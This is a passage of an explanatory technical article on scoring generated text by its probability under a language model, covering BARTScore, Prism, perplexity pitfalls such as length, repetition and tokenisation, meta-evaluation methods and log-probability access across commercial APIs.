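# Scoring generated text by its probability under a language model: how reference-free evaluation works and what it assumes

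## The idea: a good text is one the evaluator would be likely to write

Likelihood-based evaluation grades machine-generated text by its probability under a language model, called the evaluator. The grade is that probability or a number derived from it. The text being graded, called the candidate, might be a summary, a translation or a chatbot's reply. Usually the evaluator also receives the source from which another system produced the candidate, such as the article behind a summary or the foreign sentence behind a translation. The more probable the candidate is given its source, the higher its grade. The best-known versions are *BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) and *GPTScore* (2023), which adds a written instruction naming the desired quality.

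### Why references run short

The older automatic method compares the candidate with a reference, an example answer that a person has written for the same source. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, a survey by Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), points out that references are expensive because people must write and verify them, and that one per source is often too few because the same information can be worded in many ways. If the references are few or poor, the scores are unreliable. The problem is worse for open-ended tasks, such as writing a story or continuing a conversation, because there is no small set of right answers to collect and an excellent reply may share hardly any words with the reference.

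References are becoming scarcer even in translation, which has long had a good supply of them. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition for translation systems and another for the metrics that grade them. In 2025, professional translators wrote references from scratch for 14 of the 16 language pairs (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). For the 2026 metrics competition, WMT made references an optional input and announced that they would come from post-edited machine output or synthetic generation (WMT, 2026). Ten language pairs in that year's translation competition had no human reference of any kind, so Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026, *In the Blind*) built substitutes from machine translations.

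A reference-free metric needs only the source and the candidate, or the candidate alone. Translation researchers call this quality estimation. Many such metrics still depend on human labour, because they learn from large collections of human ratings.

### From tokens to a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. These are conditional probabilities: the chance of one thing given another. Write x for the source, y for the candidate, yₜ for the candidate's token at position t, and y<ₜ for all the candidate's tokens before that position. The chain rule of probability then gives the probability of the whole candidate as a product:

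p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y<ₜ, x)

The program takes the candidate's existing tokens and looks up the probability that the model gave to each of them in turn. The evaluator doesn't generate any text.

*Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing* (Thompson and Post, 2020) illustrates this with a two-word candidate. The model receives "Hello world" as x and scores the candidate "Hi world". It gives "Hi" a probability of 0.3 and then "world" a probability of 0.6, so the whole candidate has probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

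Products of this kind soon become too small to handle. For a hundred tokens with probability 0.5 each, the product is less than 10⁻³⁰. Programs therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. A token's log-probability is zero or negative, and values closer to zero mean the token is more probable. For "Hi world", the two natural logarithms are −1.20 and −0.51, which sum to −1.71 and average −0.86 per token. Such a sum or average is called a likelihood score.

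Perplexity is the exponential of the same average with its sign reversed. For "Hi world" it is about 2.4, which means roughly that the model was as uncertain at each step as if it had been choosing at random among 2.4 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

Perplexity has two uses. Model developers use it to compare models. They run several models over the same human-written passages and prefer the one with the lowest perplexity, because it predicts human writing best. Likelihood-based evaluation uses the same formula to compare texts under one fixed model. The standard is then the evaluator itself rather than human writing, so low perplexity shows only that the evaluator predicts the text well. Whether the text is also good is a separate question. Sometimes it is. Ito and colleagues cite the Scribendi Score, a metric for grammar correction built on the perplexity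 of the early language model GPT-2, which reportedly correlated with human ratings better than established reference-based metrics did. Generative perplexity extends this second use from single texts to whole systems by measuring the perplexity of a system's own samples under a separate, fixed evaluator.

### Metrics that match, metrics that learn from ratings

Yuan and colleagues sort metrics by the task they perform. One group, matching metrics, measures the overlap between candidate and reference. BLEU and ROUGE, the traditional choices for translation and summarisation, count shared words and word sequences. BERTScore compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words in context, so a synonym can count as a near match. These metrics need no human ratings, but in their usual form they need a reference. Matching metrics given the reference still took the top three ranks for individual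 segments (passages of a few sentences) in the 2025 competition, ahead of much larger models. Lavie and colleagues found this surprising and could not fully explain it, though they note that the texts that year were longer and deliberately hard.

Other metrics, such as COMET and BLEURT, are trained on human ratings. Some predict the rating itself (regression), and others learn only to score the better of two candidates higher (ranking). The system in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) is a regression model that predicts a translation's quality from the source, a reference or both. Such metrics are common in translation partly because WMT produces new ratings every year, while for other tasks someone has to pay for the ratings first.

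Training a metric on ratings does not guarantee sensible results either. When Kanojia and colleagues used reference-free metrics of this kind to pick the best of up to 26 machine translations for each of 3,277 documents, about 145 of the chosen translations were in the wrong language. Many were in fluent Russian instead of Kazakh, or in Ukrainian instead of Belarusian.

Likelihood scoring needs only a language model with its ordinary training, without references or ratings. Yuan and colleagues argue that this is also a more natural way to use such a model. Likelihood scoring uses the model's output layer, which predicts words, while metrics like BERTScore discard that layer and use the model's internal representations.

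### Prism and its successors

Thompson and Post called their metric Prism, short for "Probability is the metric". They trained one translation model on 99.8 million sentence pairs in 39 languages, with no human quality ratings, and used it in two ways. The reference-free version scores a candidate translation given the foreign source. The reference-based version scores it given a human translation in the same language, as though translating from Czech into Czech. This is effectively paraphrasing, and the model should assign a high probability to an exact copy of the reference.

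Thompson and Post give a worked case with the reference "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid."

| Candidate | Average log-probability (Prism) | Word overlap (BLEU) | Embedding similarity (LASER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | −0.13 | 100.0 | 1.000 |
| Jason attended the University of Madrid. | −0.57 | 41.1 | 0.918 |
| Jason went to school at the University of Berlin. | −1.06 | 78.3 | 0.957 |
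| Jason went school at University of Madrid. | −1.43 | 35.5 | 0.989 |

Word overlap and embedding similarity both rank the sentence with the wrong city above the correct paraphrase, while Prism ranks the paraphrase higher. Prism gives the token "Berlin" a score of −10.34, which by itself lowers the average of a sentence that is otherwise a copy. Thompson and Post chose this example to illustrate the mechanism, so it doesn't show how often the mechanism works.

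In Thompson and Post's tests on the 2019 WMT data, the source-only version of Prism agreed with human ratings of individual segments significantly better than any competing reference-free entry, in every language pair. The reference-based version did better still in every pair except German to Czech, which was also the only pair in which Prism's own model translated better than the best system it graded. They infer that an evaluator can do without references when the systems it grades translate worse than it does, but benefits from them when the systems translate better.

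BARTScore generalised the idea. A summary should contain far less than its source, so paraphrase is a poor description of summarisation. Yuan and colleagues therefore dropped that framing and asked how probable one text is given another. They also replaced the purpose-built translation model with BART, a publicly available pretrained model. GPTScore then moved to larger models that can follow instructions. More recently, Lai, Shen and colleagues (2026) object in *DiffScore* that a left-to-right model scores the early tokens of a candidate with very little context, and they replace it with a model that predicts masked tokens from the words on both sides.

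In *G-Eval*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) state the premise of this kind of scoring: language models "have learned to assign higher probabilities to high-quality and fluent texts". For their own metric, they depart from this premise and ask the model for a rating.

### Checking a metric against human ratings

Meta-evaluation tests a metric by measuring how well its scores agree with human ratings. People rate a set of candidates, often separately for aspects such as fluency, coherence or factual consistency. The metric scores the same candidates, and a correlation coefficient summarises the agreement. Spearman's ρ converts both sets of numbers to ranks and correlates the ranks. Kendall's τ, in its simplest form, is the share of candidate pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Both coefficients run from −1 to 1. Because they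 use only the order of the scores, they suit log-probabilities, which have no natural counterpart on a five-point scale.

A metric's correlation with human ratings depends heavily on which candidates are compared together. Suppose people rate two summaries of an easy article 5 and 4, and two summaries of a hard article 2 and 1. A metric gives the first pair −1.2 and −1.0, and the second pair −3.2 and −3.0. Within each article, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ are both −1, because the metric scores the worse summary higher, and anyone using it to choose between the two would pick the wrong one. Across all four summaries, however, ρ is 0.6 and τ is 0.33, because the metric scores both summaries of the easy article above both summaries of the hard one.

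SummEval, a standard collection of rated summaries, holds the output of 16 systems on 100 news articles. A within-source correlation is computed over the 16 summaries of each article, then averaged over the 100 articles. A correlation across the dataset pools all 1,600 summaries. A third option is to average each system's scores first and correlate the 16 averages, which tests whether the metric ranks systems correctly. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, compared twelve combinations of grouping and coefficient on SummEval, and no two ranked the metrics identically. Over six datasets and 32 metrics, calculating Pearson's r, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, on all the pooled outputs separated metrics most sharply and gave the most stable rankings.

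A pooled correlation can produce the same ranking every time and still be invalid, because it can consistently reward the irrelevant ability to recognise easy sources. For this reason, the WMT organisers compare segment scores only within one source. They also include a control metric that uses the source but not the translation, so it gives every translation of a source the same score. Under within-source comparison, this metric ranks near the bottom.

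A likelihood metric can do poorly at ranking whole systems but relatively well on individual segments, as UvA-MT did in the 2025 competition. It graded translations by their average token likelihood under a specially calibrated version of Google's Gemma 3 model. For language pairs with references, it came last in Lavie and colleagues' summary of how well metrics rank whole systems, with an accuracy of 0.466. When translations of the same source segment were compared, it scored 0.464 on a different accuracy measure, ahead of eleven of the twelve general-purpose models that the organisers had prompted for ratings. The same model was also an entry in the translation competition, so it graded some of its own output.

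Human ratings remain the standard for evaluating generated text, but they are expensive. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) proposes using metrics to supplement ratings instead of replacing them. Its procedure uses a small rated sample to correct the metric's bias and a large unrated one to reduce noise, then judges the metric by the share of human ratings it saves. Likelihood scores usually have a more ambitious use, as grades in their own right.

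### Five assumptions

That reading rests on five assumptions:

1. Probability follows quality, so that the better of two candidates is also the more probable one under the evaluator.
2. Scores of different texts are comparable, and a gap between them reflects quality and not length, subject or the difficulty of the source.
3. The conditioning text, whether a source or an instruction, directs the score to the aspect in question.
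4. The evaluator is competent to judge the candidates and impartial between the systems that produced them.
5. Nobody wrote, selected or tuned the candidates to obtain a high score from the evaluator.

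## Computing the score token by token

A likelihood score takes only a few steps to compute, but small choices in those steps can change which of two texts scores higher. The calculation also limits which scores can be meaningfully compared.

### From text to log-probabilities

The computation has five steps:

1. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the source and the candidate.
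2. The scoring program feeds both to the evaluator.
3. At each position in the candidate, the evaluator produces a number for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1.
4. The program takes the logarithm of the probability given to the candidate's actual token.
5. It multiplies each logarithm by a weight and adds up the results.

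The type of model determines where the source goes. BART has an encoder that reads the source and a decoder that predicts the candidate. Models such as GPT-2 and Llama read a single sequence, so the program joins the source and the candidate and includes only the candidate's tokens in the score.

A transformer, the kind of network behind BART and most other language models, can compute its predictions for every position in parallel when it scores a text, because all the tokens are already there. When it generates text, it has to work one token at a time, since it can't predict the fifth token until it has chosen the fourth. During scoring, a mask stops each prediction from using later tokens. For "The bridge closed Monday", the model predicts "closed" from "The bridge", and in the same pass it predicts "Monday" from "The bridge closed". It uses the candidate's own words as context even where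 it would have generated different ones. Nothing in this process is random, so scoring the same text twice gives the same result, apart from tiny rounding differences.

The released BARTScore program, *bart_score.py*, follows this procedure. It passes the candidate to BART as "labels", meaning the tokens to predict, and never calls the model's text-generation function. By default it cuts both texts off at 1,024 tokens. BART therefore receives only the beginning of a longer article, and a correct statement taken from the end may get a low probability.

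*Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) lists the log-probabilities that BARTScore assigns to the tokens of a short translation. In this example, BARTScore conditions on a reference, "Mike goes to the bookstore with my friend on Thursday."

| Mike | went | to | the | bookstore | with | my | friend | Thursday | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
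| −4.44 | −2.67 | −0.49 | −0.71 | −2.30 | −0.61 | −0.96 | −0.10 | −2.42 | −0.13 |

Each value depends on the words before it. In an earlier version of this candidate without the word "my", "friend" scored −4.78. The added "my" scores −0.96, but it raises the score of "friend" by 4.68.

The ten values sum to −14.83, so their average is −1.48. Lu and colleagues report −1.24, which is the same sum divided by twelve, probably because BART's tokeniser adds a start marker and an end marker to every text and *bart_score.py* counts both in the length. If the model gives these markers a probability close to 1, they barely change the sum but raise the average, especially for short texts.

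### Adding or averaging

Yuan and colleagues define BARTScore as a weighted sum, in which ωₜ is the weight of the token at position t:

score(y | x) = ∑ₜ ωₜ log p(yₜ | y<ₜ, x)

The weights could make some words count more than others. Yuan and colleagues tried ignoring very common words, giving rarer words more weight, and weighting each token by its prior probability. None of these outperformed equal weights, so they weighted all tokens equally.

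The score is a sum if every weight is 1, and an average if every weight is 1/m, where m is the number of tokens in the candidate. In practice, BARTScore is an average. Lu and colleagues write it that way, and *bart_score.py* also divides by the number of tokens.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Take two invented candidates, and treat each word as one token:

| Candidate | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Mean of logs |
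|---|---|---|---|
| A: The bridge closed Monday | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 | −2.53 | −0.63 |
| B: The bridge closed Monday after inspectors found cracks | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 | −3.84 | −0.48 |

A has the better sum and B has the better mean. Both candidates begin with the same four words, and B adds "after inspectors found cracks". The added words have a total log-probability of −1.31, which lowers the sum, but their average of −0.33 is higher than the opening's −0.63, so they raise the mean. An extra token can never raise the sum, because no log-probability is above zero. It raises the mean whenever its log-probability is higher than the mean so far.

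Summing therefore favours short candidates, including summaries that leave out something important. Averaging removes the automatic penalty for length but rewards predictable padding. Neither method accounts for whether the reader needed to know about the cracks. Perplexity is calculated from the mean, so it also ranks B (1.62) ahead of A (1.88).

### Length, repetition and punctuation

Averaging doesn't make texts of different lengths comparable either. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, using 2,786 texts of 3 to 481 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection drawn from Wikipedia's "good" and "featured" articles. They assumed all the texts were well written, so a sound measure of quality should have given them similar values. They scored each text with GPT-2 Large, without giving it any source.

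Perplexity varied widely among texts shorter than 25 tokens, most of which scored between 100 and 1,000. It fell as the texts grew longer and became fairly stable above about 100 tokens.

The main cause is probably that early tokens lack context, the weakness of left-to-right models that Lai and colleagues criticise. *Ask a Local* (2025), a paper on detecting false statements in model answers, notes that the first few tokens often have higher perplexity. In a short text, those tokens account for much of the average.

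An example from Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. They split a two-sentence passage about the Roman emperor Nero. Alone, the first sentence had a perplexity of 77.3 and the second 187.9. The whole passage had a perplexity of 60.6, lower than either part. If context made no difference, the combined value would lie between the two, at about 107. These figures imply that the second sentence's perplexity drops from 188 to about 40 when the first sentence precedes it.

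In conditional metrics such as BARTScore, the source text gives the model context for a candidate's opening words, so the length effect should be weaker. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

They did test repetition, a common fault in generated text, by repeating the last token or last few tokens of each text up to twelve times. This repetition makes a text worse, so its perplexity should rise.

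| Change to each text | Mean perplexity | Texts whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 412.0 | n/a |
| Last token repeated once | 235.4 | 70.2% |
| Last token repeated 3 times | 87.8 | 24.6% |
| Last token repeated 9 times | 36.5 | 0.5% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated once | 35.7 | 2.4% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated 12 times | 4.8 | 0% |

Wang and colleagues write that perplexity falls significantly even when a single token appears one extra time. The mean did fall, but it is a poor guide here because a few texts had enormous values (the standard deviation for the original texts was 3,546). Perplexity rose for 70% of the texts after that change, as it should. The results for longer repetitions don't depend on a few extreme texts. When the last ten tokens appeared twice, perplexity fell for nearly every text. The extra length explains part of the fall, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.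 The rest occurs because more repetition is a good prediction once a phrase has begun to repeat.

Newer evaluators still have this weakness, which developers can also exploit on purpose. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) altered a language model's internal workings and used Llama 3.1 8B, a stronger model, to measure the perplexity of the resulting text. The perplexity scores did not match a separate measure of coherence, and highly repetitive, incoherent answers could have low perplexity. The paper hypothesizes that after twenty copies of the same token, a model will reasonably assign high probability to twenty more, but it does not include a controlled test like that of Wang and colleagues.

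*RangeSWA* (2026), a paper on generating longer texts with diffusion language models, still uses GPT-2 Large to compute generative perplexity but warns that a low value may come from heavy repetition. It therefore also reports unigram entropy, which is low when a text keeps reusing a small set of words, and the share of four-word sequences that repeat. For one of the models in the study, the paper doesn't count a result as the best if its entropy is below 5, however low its perplexity.

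Punctuation has a large effect on perplexity. On a differently filtered set of the WikiText-2 texts, Wang and colleagues found that removing only the final punctuation mark raised mean perplexity from 169.3 to 279.5, and removing all punctuation raised it to 690.2. Some increase is reasonable when all punctuation is removed, because the text becomes harder to read, but few readers would mind a missing full stop. A few extreme texts strongly affect these means.

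Short sentences changed the most, partly because each token has more weight in their average. A final full stop is usually easy to predict, so it lowers the perplexity. The second Nero sentence has ten tokens and a perplexity of 187.9. If the model gave its full stop a probability of 1, removing it would raise the perplexity to about 336. For a text of 100 tokens with a perplexity of 30, removing such a full stop would raise it only to about 31.

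Wang and colleagues used only GPT-2 Large, so the length and punctuation effects may be larger or smaller in newer models. But the causes of these effects apply to any per-token average from a left-to-right model.

### Why the tokeniser matters

A per-token average also depends on how the evaluator splits the text into tokens. Suppose a second evaluator assigns the same probabilities to the bridge sentences but splits "inspectors" into "inspect" and "ors", with probabilities of 0.7 and 1. Candidate B's sum is still −3.84, but its mean improves from −0.48 to −0.43 because the sum is now divided by nine tokens instead of eight.

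Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, demonstrate the problem with untrained models that give every token in their vocabulary the same probability. The average negative log-probability per token then equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With base-2 logarithms, that is 8 bits for a vocabulary of 256 tokens and about 15.6 bits for one of 50,000. The model with the smaller vocabulary looks much better, although neither has learned anything.

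The usual remedy is to divide the total by a quantity that doesn't depend on the tokeniser. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) divides by the number of words. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) also recommends bits per byte, which divides by the number of bytes used to store the text.

Schaeffer and Koyejo show that this description is too strong. Bits per byte equals tokens per byte multiplied by bits per token. With a larger vocabulary, the same text takes fewer tokens but each token takes more bits, and the two changes do not cancel out. Among untrained models, the vocabulary size with the best score is about 24,000 tokens for English web text, 504 for Hindi, and about 117,000 for Russian. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no metric can satisfy three reasonable conditions together: only the true distribution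 of text gets the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models tie.

Dividing by bytes corrects the error in the "inspectors" example, because both evaluators would then give the same score. This correction is less useful for choosing an evaluator. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined models that had the same layers and training documents but used 85 different tokenisers. Across four benchmarks, bits per byte explained less than a tenth of the variation in the models' results.

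The same sentence can be split into tokens in several ways. For example, "inspectors" can be one token or two. A language model gives some probability to each of these token sequences, but the program scores only the one that the tokeniser produces, so the score understates the sentence's full probability. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* notes that adding up the probabilities of all the possible sequences is not feasible.

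Evaluators differ in architecture and training data as well as tokeniser. *Ask a Local* put perplexities from several models on a common scale before comparing them. For each model, it shifted and rescaled the values so that the question's tokens had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then applied the same adjustment to the answer. This works because the question contains no false statements of the kind the method is meant to detect. A likelihood score has no such built-in baseline, so comparing how two evaluators rank the candidates is safer than comparing their raw scores.

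### Why the source matters

Scores for different source texts are not comparable, even under a single evaluator. Suppose one sentence has two equally good translations, and an ideal evaluator gives each a probability of 0.5. Another sentence has a thousand equally good translations, and each gets 0.001. None of these translations has any fault, but the log-probability is −0.69 for each translation of the first sentence and −6.91 for each translation of the second. The gap reflects only how many good translations each sentence has.

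Subject matter has a similar effect. Three of the sentences Wang and colleagues print are 16 or 17 tokens long and come from the same collection of well-written articles. A sentence listing video games that feature the wrestler Brock Lesnar has a perplexity of 26.3, while one about the Great Fire of Rome has 62.8 and one about Nero's rulings has 77.3. GPT-2 scored these sentences without a source, but a source rarely determines every word of a candidate, so some of this variation is likely to remain in conditional scores.

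Some metrics subtract a baseline probability to make scores more comparable across texts. The simplest safeguard is to compare only candidates written from the same source, as the WMT organisers do. It also helps if the candidates are of similar length.

### Which models can act as evaluators

Likelihood scoring requires access to the probabilities that the evaluator assigns to text it did not generate. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters can be downloaded, can read these probabilities. Many commercial services return log-probabilities only for tokens that the model has just generated, which is enough to read the probability of a verdict such as "Yes" but not to score a candidate.

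OpenAI's older completions interface allowed this. A user could submit the source and the candidate together as a prompt, turn on the "echo" setting to get the prompt back, and request log-probabilities with it. In 2023 OpenAI labelled this interface "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models on it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Create completion* page still described both settings but named only three models: gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page had set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three and 23 October for the remaining completions versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. By 18 November OpenAI no longer listed any of them among its upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that they are gone. In its newer Responses interface, OpenAI offers log-probabilities only with "assistant messages", which the model writes.

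Google has also reduced access. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform, but only for the tokens the model generated and their main alternatives. In August 2026 a developer asked on Google's forum why newer models no longer returned them, and was told that this was intentional for all Gemini 3 models (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). Developers can use Anthropic's Claude models through software written for OpenAI's interface, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists the log-probability settings as "ignored".

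Companies that host open-weight models give more access to log-probabilities for the prompt. According to Together AI's *Create completion* page, users can get them by combining "echo" with a request for log-probabilities. Fireworks AI's *Create Completion* page describes the same setting and a variant, "echo_last", that returns only the last N tokens of the prompt. This variant is well suited to likelihood scoring because the user can put the candidate at the end and leave out the values for a long source.

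In practice, the evaluator will usually be an open-weight model, even when the candidates come from a stronger closed one. Thompson and Post concluded that an evaluator still benefits from references when the candidates come from a stronger model.

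## BARTScore: conditioning on the source or on a reference

BART's developers trained it to reconstruct passages they had corrupted. Its encoder can take any text as input, and its decoder can score any other text given that input. Yuan and colleagues use this flexibility to define four versions of BARTScore.

### Four directions

| Text given to the model | Text it scores | Name | Intended use |
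|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Candidate | Faithfulness | Factual consistency, relevance, coherence, fluency |
| Reference | Candidate | Precision | Whether the candidate keeps to the reference's content |
| Candidate | Reference | Recall | How much of the reference's content the candidate covers |
| Average of precision and recall | | F score | Informativeness, adequacy |

Only the faithfulness version is reference-free.

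Precision and recall can differ sharply for the same candidate. Suppose the reference is "The bridge closed Monday after inspectors found cracks" and the candidate is "The bridge closed Monday". Precision is high because every word of the candidate is easy to predict from the reference. Recall is low because the candidate doesn't mention inspectors or cracks, so those words get low probabilities when the reference is predicted from it. A candidate that repeats the whole reference and adds that two people were hurt has high recall and low precision. The F score is the plain average of the two values, although in other fields the term usually means a harmonic mean.

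Of the scoring directions, recall most closely matches the aspect it is used to measure, which is coverage. Raters who use the "pyramid" method break the reference into separate facts and count how many the candidate contains. The recall version measures something similar, because the words that express a fact in the reference are harder to predict if the candidate leaves that fact out. Faithfulness suits factual consistency because a statement with no basis in the source should be improbable given the source. Adequacy requires both precision and recall, because an adequate translation neither loses nor adds anything.

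The case for using the faithfulness version to judge fluency and coherence is weaker. These are qualities of the candidate alone, and Yuan and colleagues say only that the same measure can also estimate them. This has some basis, because an ungrammatical phrase will lower the score whatever the source contains. But each summary gets a single score, so a fluent but false summary can't be rated high for fluency and low for factual consistency. On SummEval, Yuan and colleagues compare the same kind of score with separate human ratings of coherence, factual consistency, fluency and informativeness.

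The recall version has the advantage of always scoring the reference, which is the same for every candidate, so the candidate's length and punctuation do not enter the average. The drawback is that the candidate's wording doesn't enter it either, so a clumsy text that contains the right facts may score well. Lai and colleagues also describe scoring the source given the candidate, which estimates coverage without a reference.

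### Further training and short prompts

Yuan and colleagues tried two ways of improving the basic metric. One was to train BART further on tasks closer to evaluation. For summaries, they started with a public version of BART already fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with short summaries. They then trained it on 30,000 examples from ParaBank2, a large collection of paraphrases, which took less than an hour on two graphics cards. Neither collection contains quality ratings, so BARTScore is still not trained on human judgments of machine-written text.

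The other extension added a short phrase, or prompt, to one of the texts. The prompt lists started with "in summary" for the source-to-candidate direction and "in other words" for comparisons with a reference. Synonyms from a website brought the totals to 70 and 34 prompts, respectively. The lists include "to cut a long story short", "not to beat about the bush" and "videlicet". An earlier automatic search for prompts gave worse results.

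In the experiments on summaries and data-to-text, the prompt goes before the text that the model scores. For example, the decoder predicts a summary as a continuation of "In short". The program scores the text with every prompt in the list and averages the results. This took too much computation for the larger translation datasets, so Yuan and colleagues used 2018 data to choose a single prompt, "Such as", and applied it to the 2019 test.

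The BARTScore formula counts the prompt's own tokens in the average. In the source-to-candidate direction, the prompt comes before the candidate, so its tokens have the same log-probabilities for every candidate written from a given source. But they make up a larger share of the average for a short candidate than for a long one, so a prompt can change which of two candidates scores higher even if it doesn't change the probabilities of their words.

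### Results with and without references

The original evaluation covered 16 datasets. Some of them have ratings for several aspects, which gives 22 settings in all, and BARTScore did best in 16. These settings divide evenly by what the model received:

- **With references (11 settings):** seven language pairs from the 2019 WMT data, three data-to-text datasets and REALSumm, a set of news summaries with pyramid scores.
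- **With the source only (11 settings):** four aspects each on SummEval and NeR18, plus three tests of factual consistency, Rank19 and the two QAGS datasets.

Yuan and colleagues chose the scoring direction partly to suit the data. They used the F score for translation, where the source is in another language, and for data-to-text, where the source is a structured record of facts about a restaurant or hotel. The F score also allowed a fair comparison with earlier metrics. For REALSumm, they used recall because its ratings measure coverage of the reference.

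By the paper's figures, BARTScore had the highest result in all 11 source-only settings but in only five of the 11 settings with references. This difference is weaker evidence for reference-free scoring than it seems, because the competition was uneven. The translation tests, which used references, included COMET and BLEURT, two metrics trained on human ratings, while the source-only tests included no metric of that kind.

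The count of 16 also uses BARTScore's best variant in each setting. On SummEval alone, the best results on the four aspects came from three different variants. Someone with a new task and no human ratings wouldn't know which variant to choose.

The table compares the variants using Kendall's τ for translation, the share of correct choices for Rank19, Pearson's r for QAGS, and Spearman's ρ for the rest. The prompts column shows results after adding prompts to the variant that had done best on each dataset.

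| Test | BART alone | + CNN/DailyMail | + ParaBank2 as well | + prompts | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, average | 0.281 | 0.317 | 0.331 | 0.337 | 0.339 (COMET) |
| Data-to-text, average | 0.190 | 0.228 | 0.242 | 0.270 | 0.219 (Prism) |
| REALSumm coverage | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.488 | 0.498 (ROUGE-1) |
| SummEval coherence | 0.322 | 0.448 | 0.424 | 0.407 | 0.284 (BERTScore) |
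| NeR18 coherence | 0.679 | 0.653 | 0.657 | 0.701 | 0.573 (Prism) |
| Rank19 | 0.684 | 0.836 | 0.788 | 0.796 | 0.780 (Prism) |
| QAGS, CNN | 0.661 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.719 | 0.576 (BERTScore) |
| QAGS, XSUM | 0.009 | 0.184 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.175 (QAGS metric) |

BARTScore's most impressive result was on Rank19, which has 373 cases, each with a source sentence, a correct summary sentence and an incorrect one. BARTScore gave the correct sentence the higher score 83.6% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the human baseline and 50% for random guessing. Because both sentences come from the same source, the difficulty of the source cannot affect the outcome.

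The two QAGS datasets lack that protection. Each has one summary per article, all from one system, so a correlation has to compare summaries of different articles. BARTScore's correlation was still 0.735 on the CNN articles, but only 0.184 on XSUM, whose summaries are single sentences that paraphrase heavily. The QAGS metric, which was designed for this kind of checking, did slightly worse on XSUM.

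One possible reason for the low XSUM figure is that another version of BART generated the summaries. That model assigned the false statements in them enough probability to produce them, and a closely related evaluator may also give them high probabilities. Yuan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Training data as a standard of quality

On SummEval, training the evaluator on CNN/DailyMail raised the correlation with human coherence ratings from 0.322 to 0.448. Correlations for the other three aspects rose by 0.07 to 0.11. The rated texts and the way the metric calculates its average stayed the same, and only the evaluator's training changed.

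Part of the gain probably comes from learning the task. BART's original training teaches it to reproduce a whole passage, but a summary leaves most of the passage out, so training on summaries helps the model predict them. This training also seems to have a more general benefit, because it improved results for translation and for descriptions of hotels and restaurants.

But SummEval's candidates are also summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. The trained evaluator has learned how summaries in that collection usually look, including their length, their order and the kinds of facts they select, so a high score partly reflects a candidate's resemblance to them. The metric needs no reference when it scores a text, but the many references used to train it help determine which texts score well.

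The results on NeR18 fit this reading. Its articles and summaries come from a different collection, Newsroom, and the same training lowered the correlation for all four aspects by about 0.03 to 0.04. Yuan and colleagues point out that NeR18 has only seven systems of clearly different quality, so BART did well on it from the start. That explains why training had little room to raise the correlations, but not why it slightly lowered all of them.

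Paraphrase training also helped only on some tasks. It improved results in translation and data-to-text, where the candidate should say the same thing as the reference. For summaries, it reduced accuracy on Rank19 from 0.836 to 0.788 and the XSUM correlation from 0.184 to 0.074. Yuan and colleagues consider this drop reasonable because a summary is not a paraphrase of its article.

BARTScore's performance also depends on training in specialised fields. *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models*, a review of work on electronic health records, lists results for machine-written conclusions to reports on PET scans (a type of medical imaging). Ordinary BARTScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.474 with human quality scores. A version adapted to PET reports reached 0.568, the highest value listed for that task. Anyone who adapts a metric this way must also choose whose reports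 to train it on, and any flaws in those reports become part of the standard the metric applies.

### What the prompts changed

Yuan and colleagues counted how many of their prompts improved the correlation for each group of aspects. Almost all the prompts helped with semantic overlap, which includes informativeness, relevance and coverage. Only a few helped with factual consistency, and the effect on fluency and coherence was unpredictable. Averaging over all the prompts lowered the results on Rank19 and both QAGS datasets.

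The BARTScore paper doesn't explain this pattern. A phrase such as "in short" signals that a condensed restatement follows, which may make the score more sensitive to whether the main content is present. The phrase contains no information about whether that content is true.

"Such as" has even less to do with the quality of a translation, yet adding it raised the German–English correlation from 0.205 to 0.238, above both COMET and BLEURT. The paper's introduction highlights this gain, but none of the other six language pairs changed by more than 0.005. When Lu and colleagues ran the released program on translations from 2020, the benefit was more widely spread, and prompting raised the average over five well-resourced language pairs from 0.107 to 0.116. So the effect seems real, but nobody could have predicted its size from the phrase's meaning.

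### Extractive summaries and shared progress

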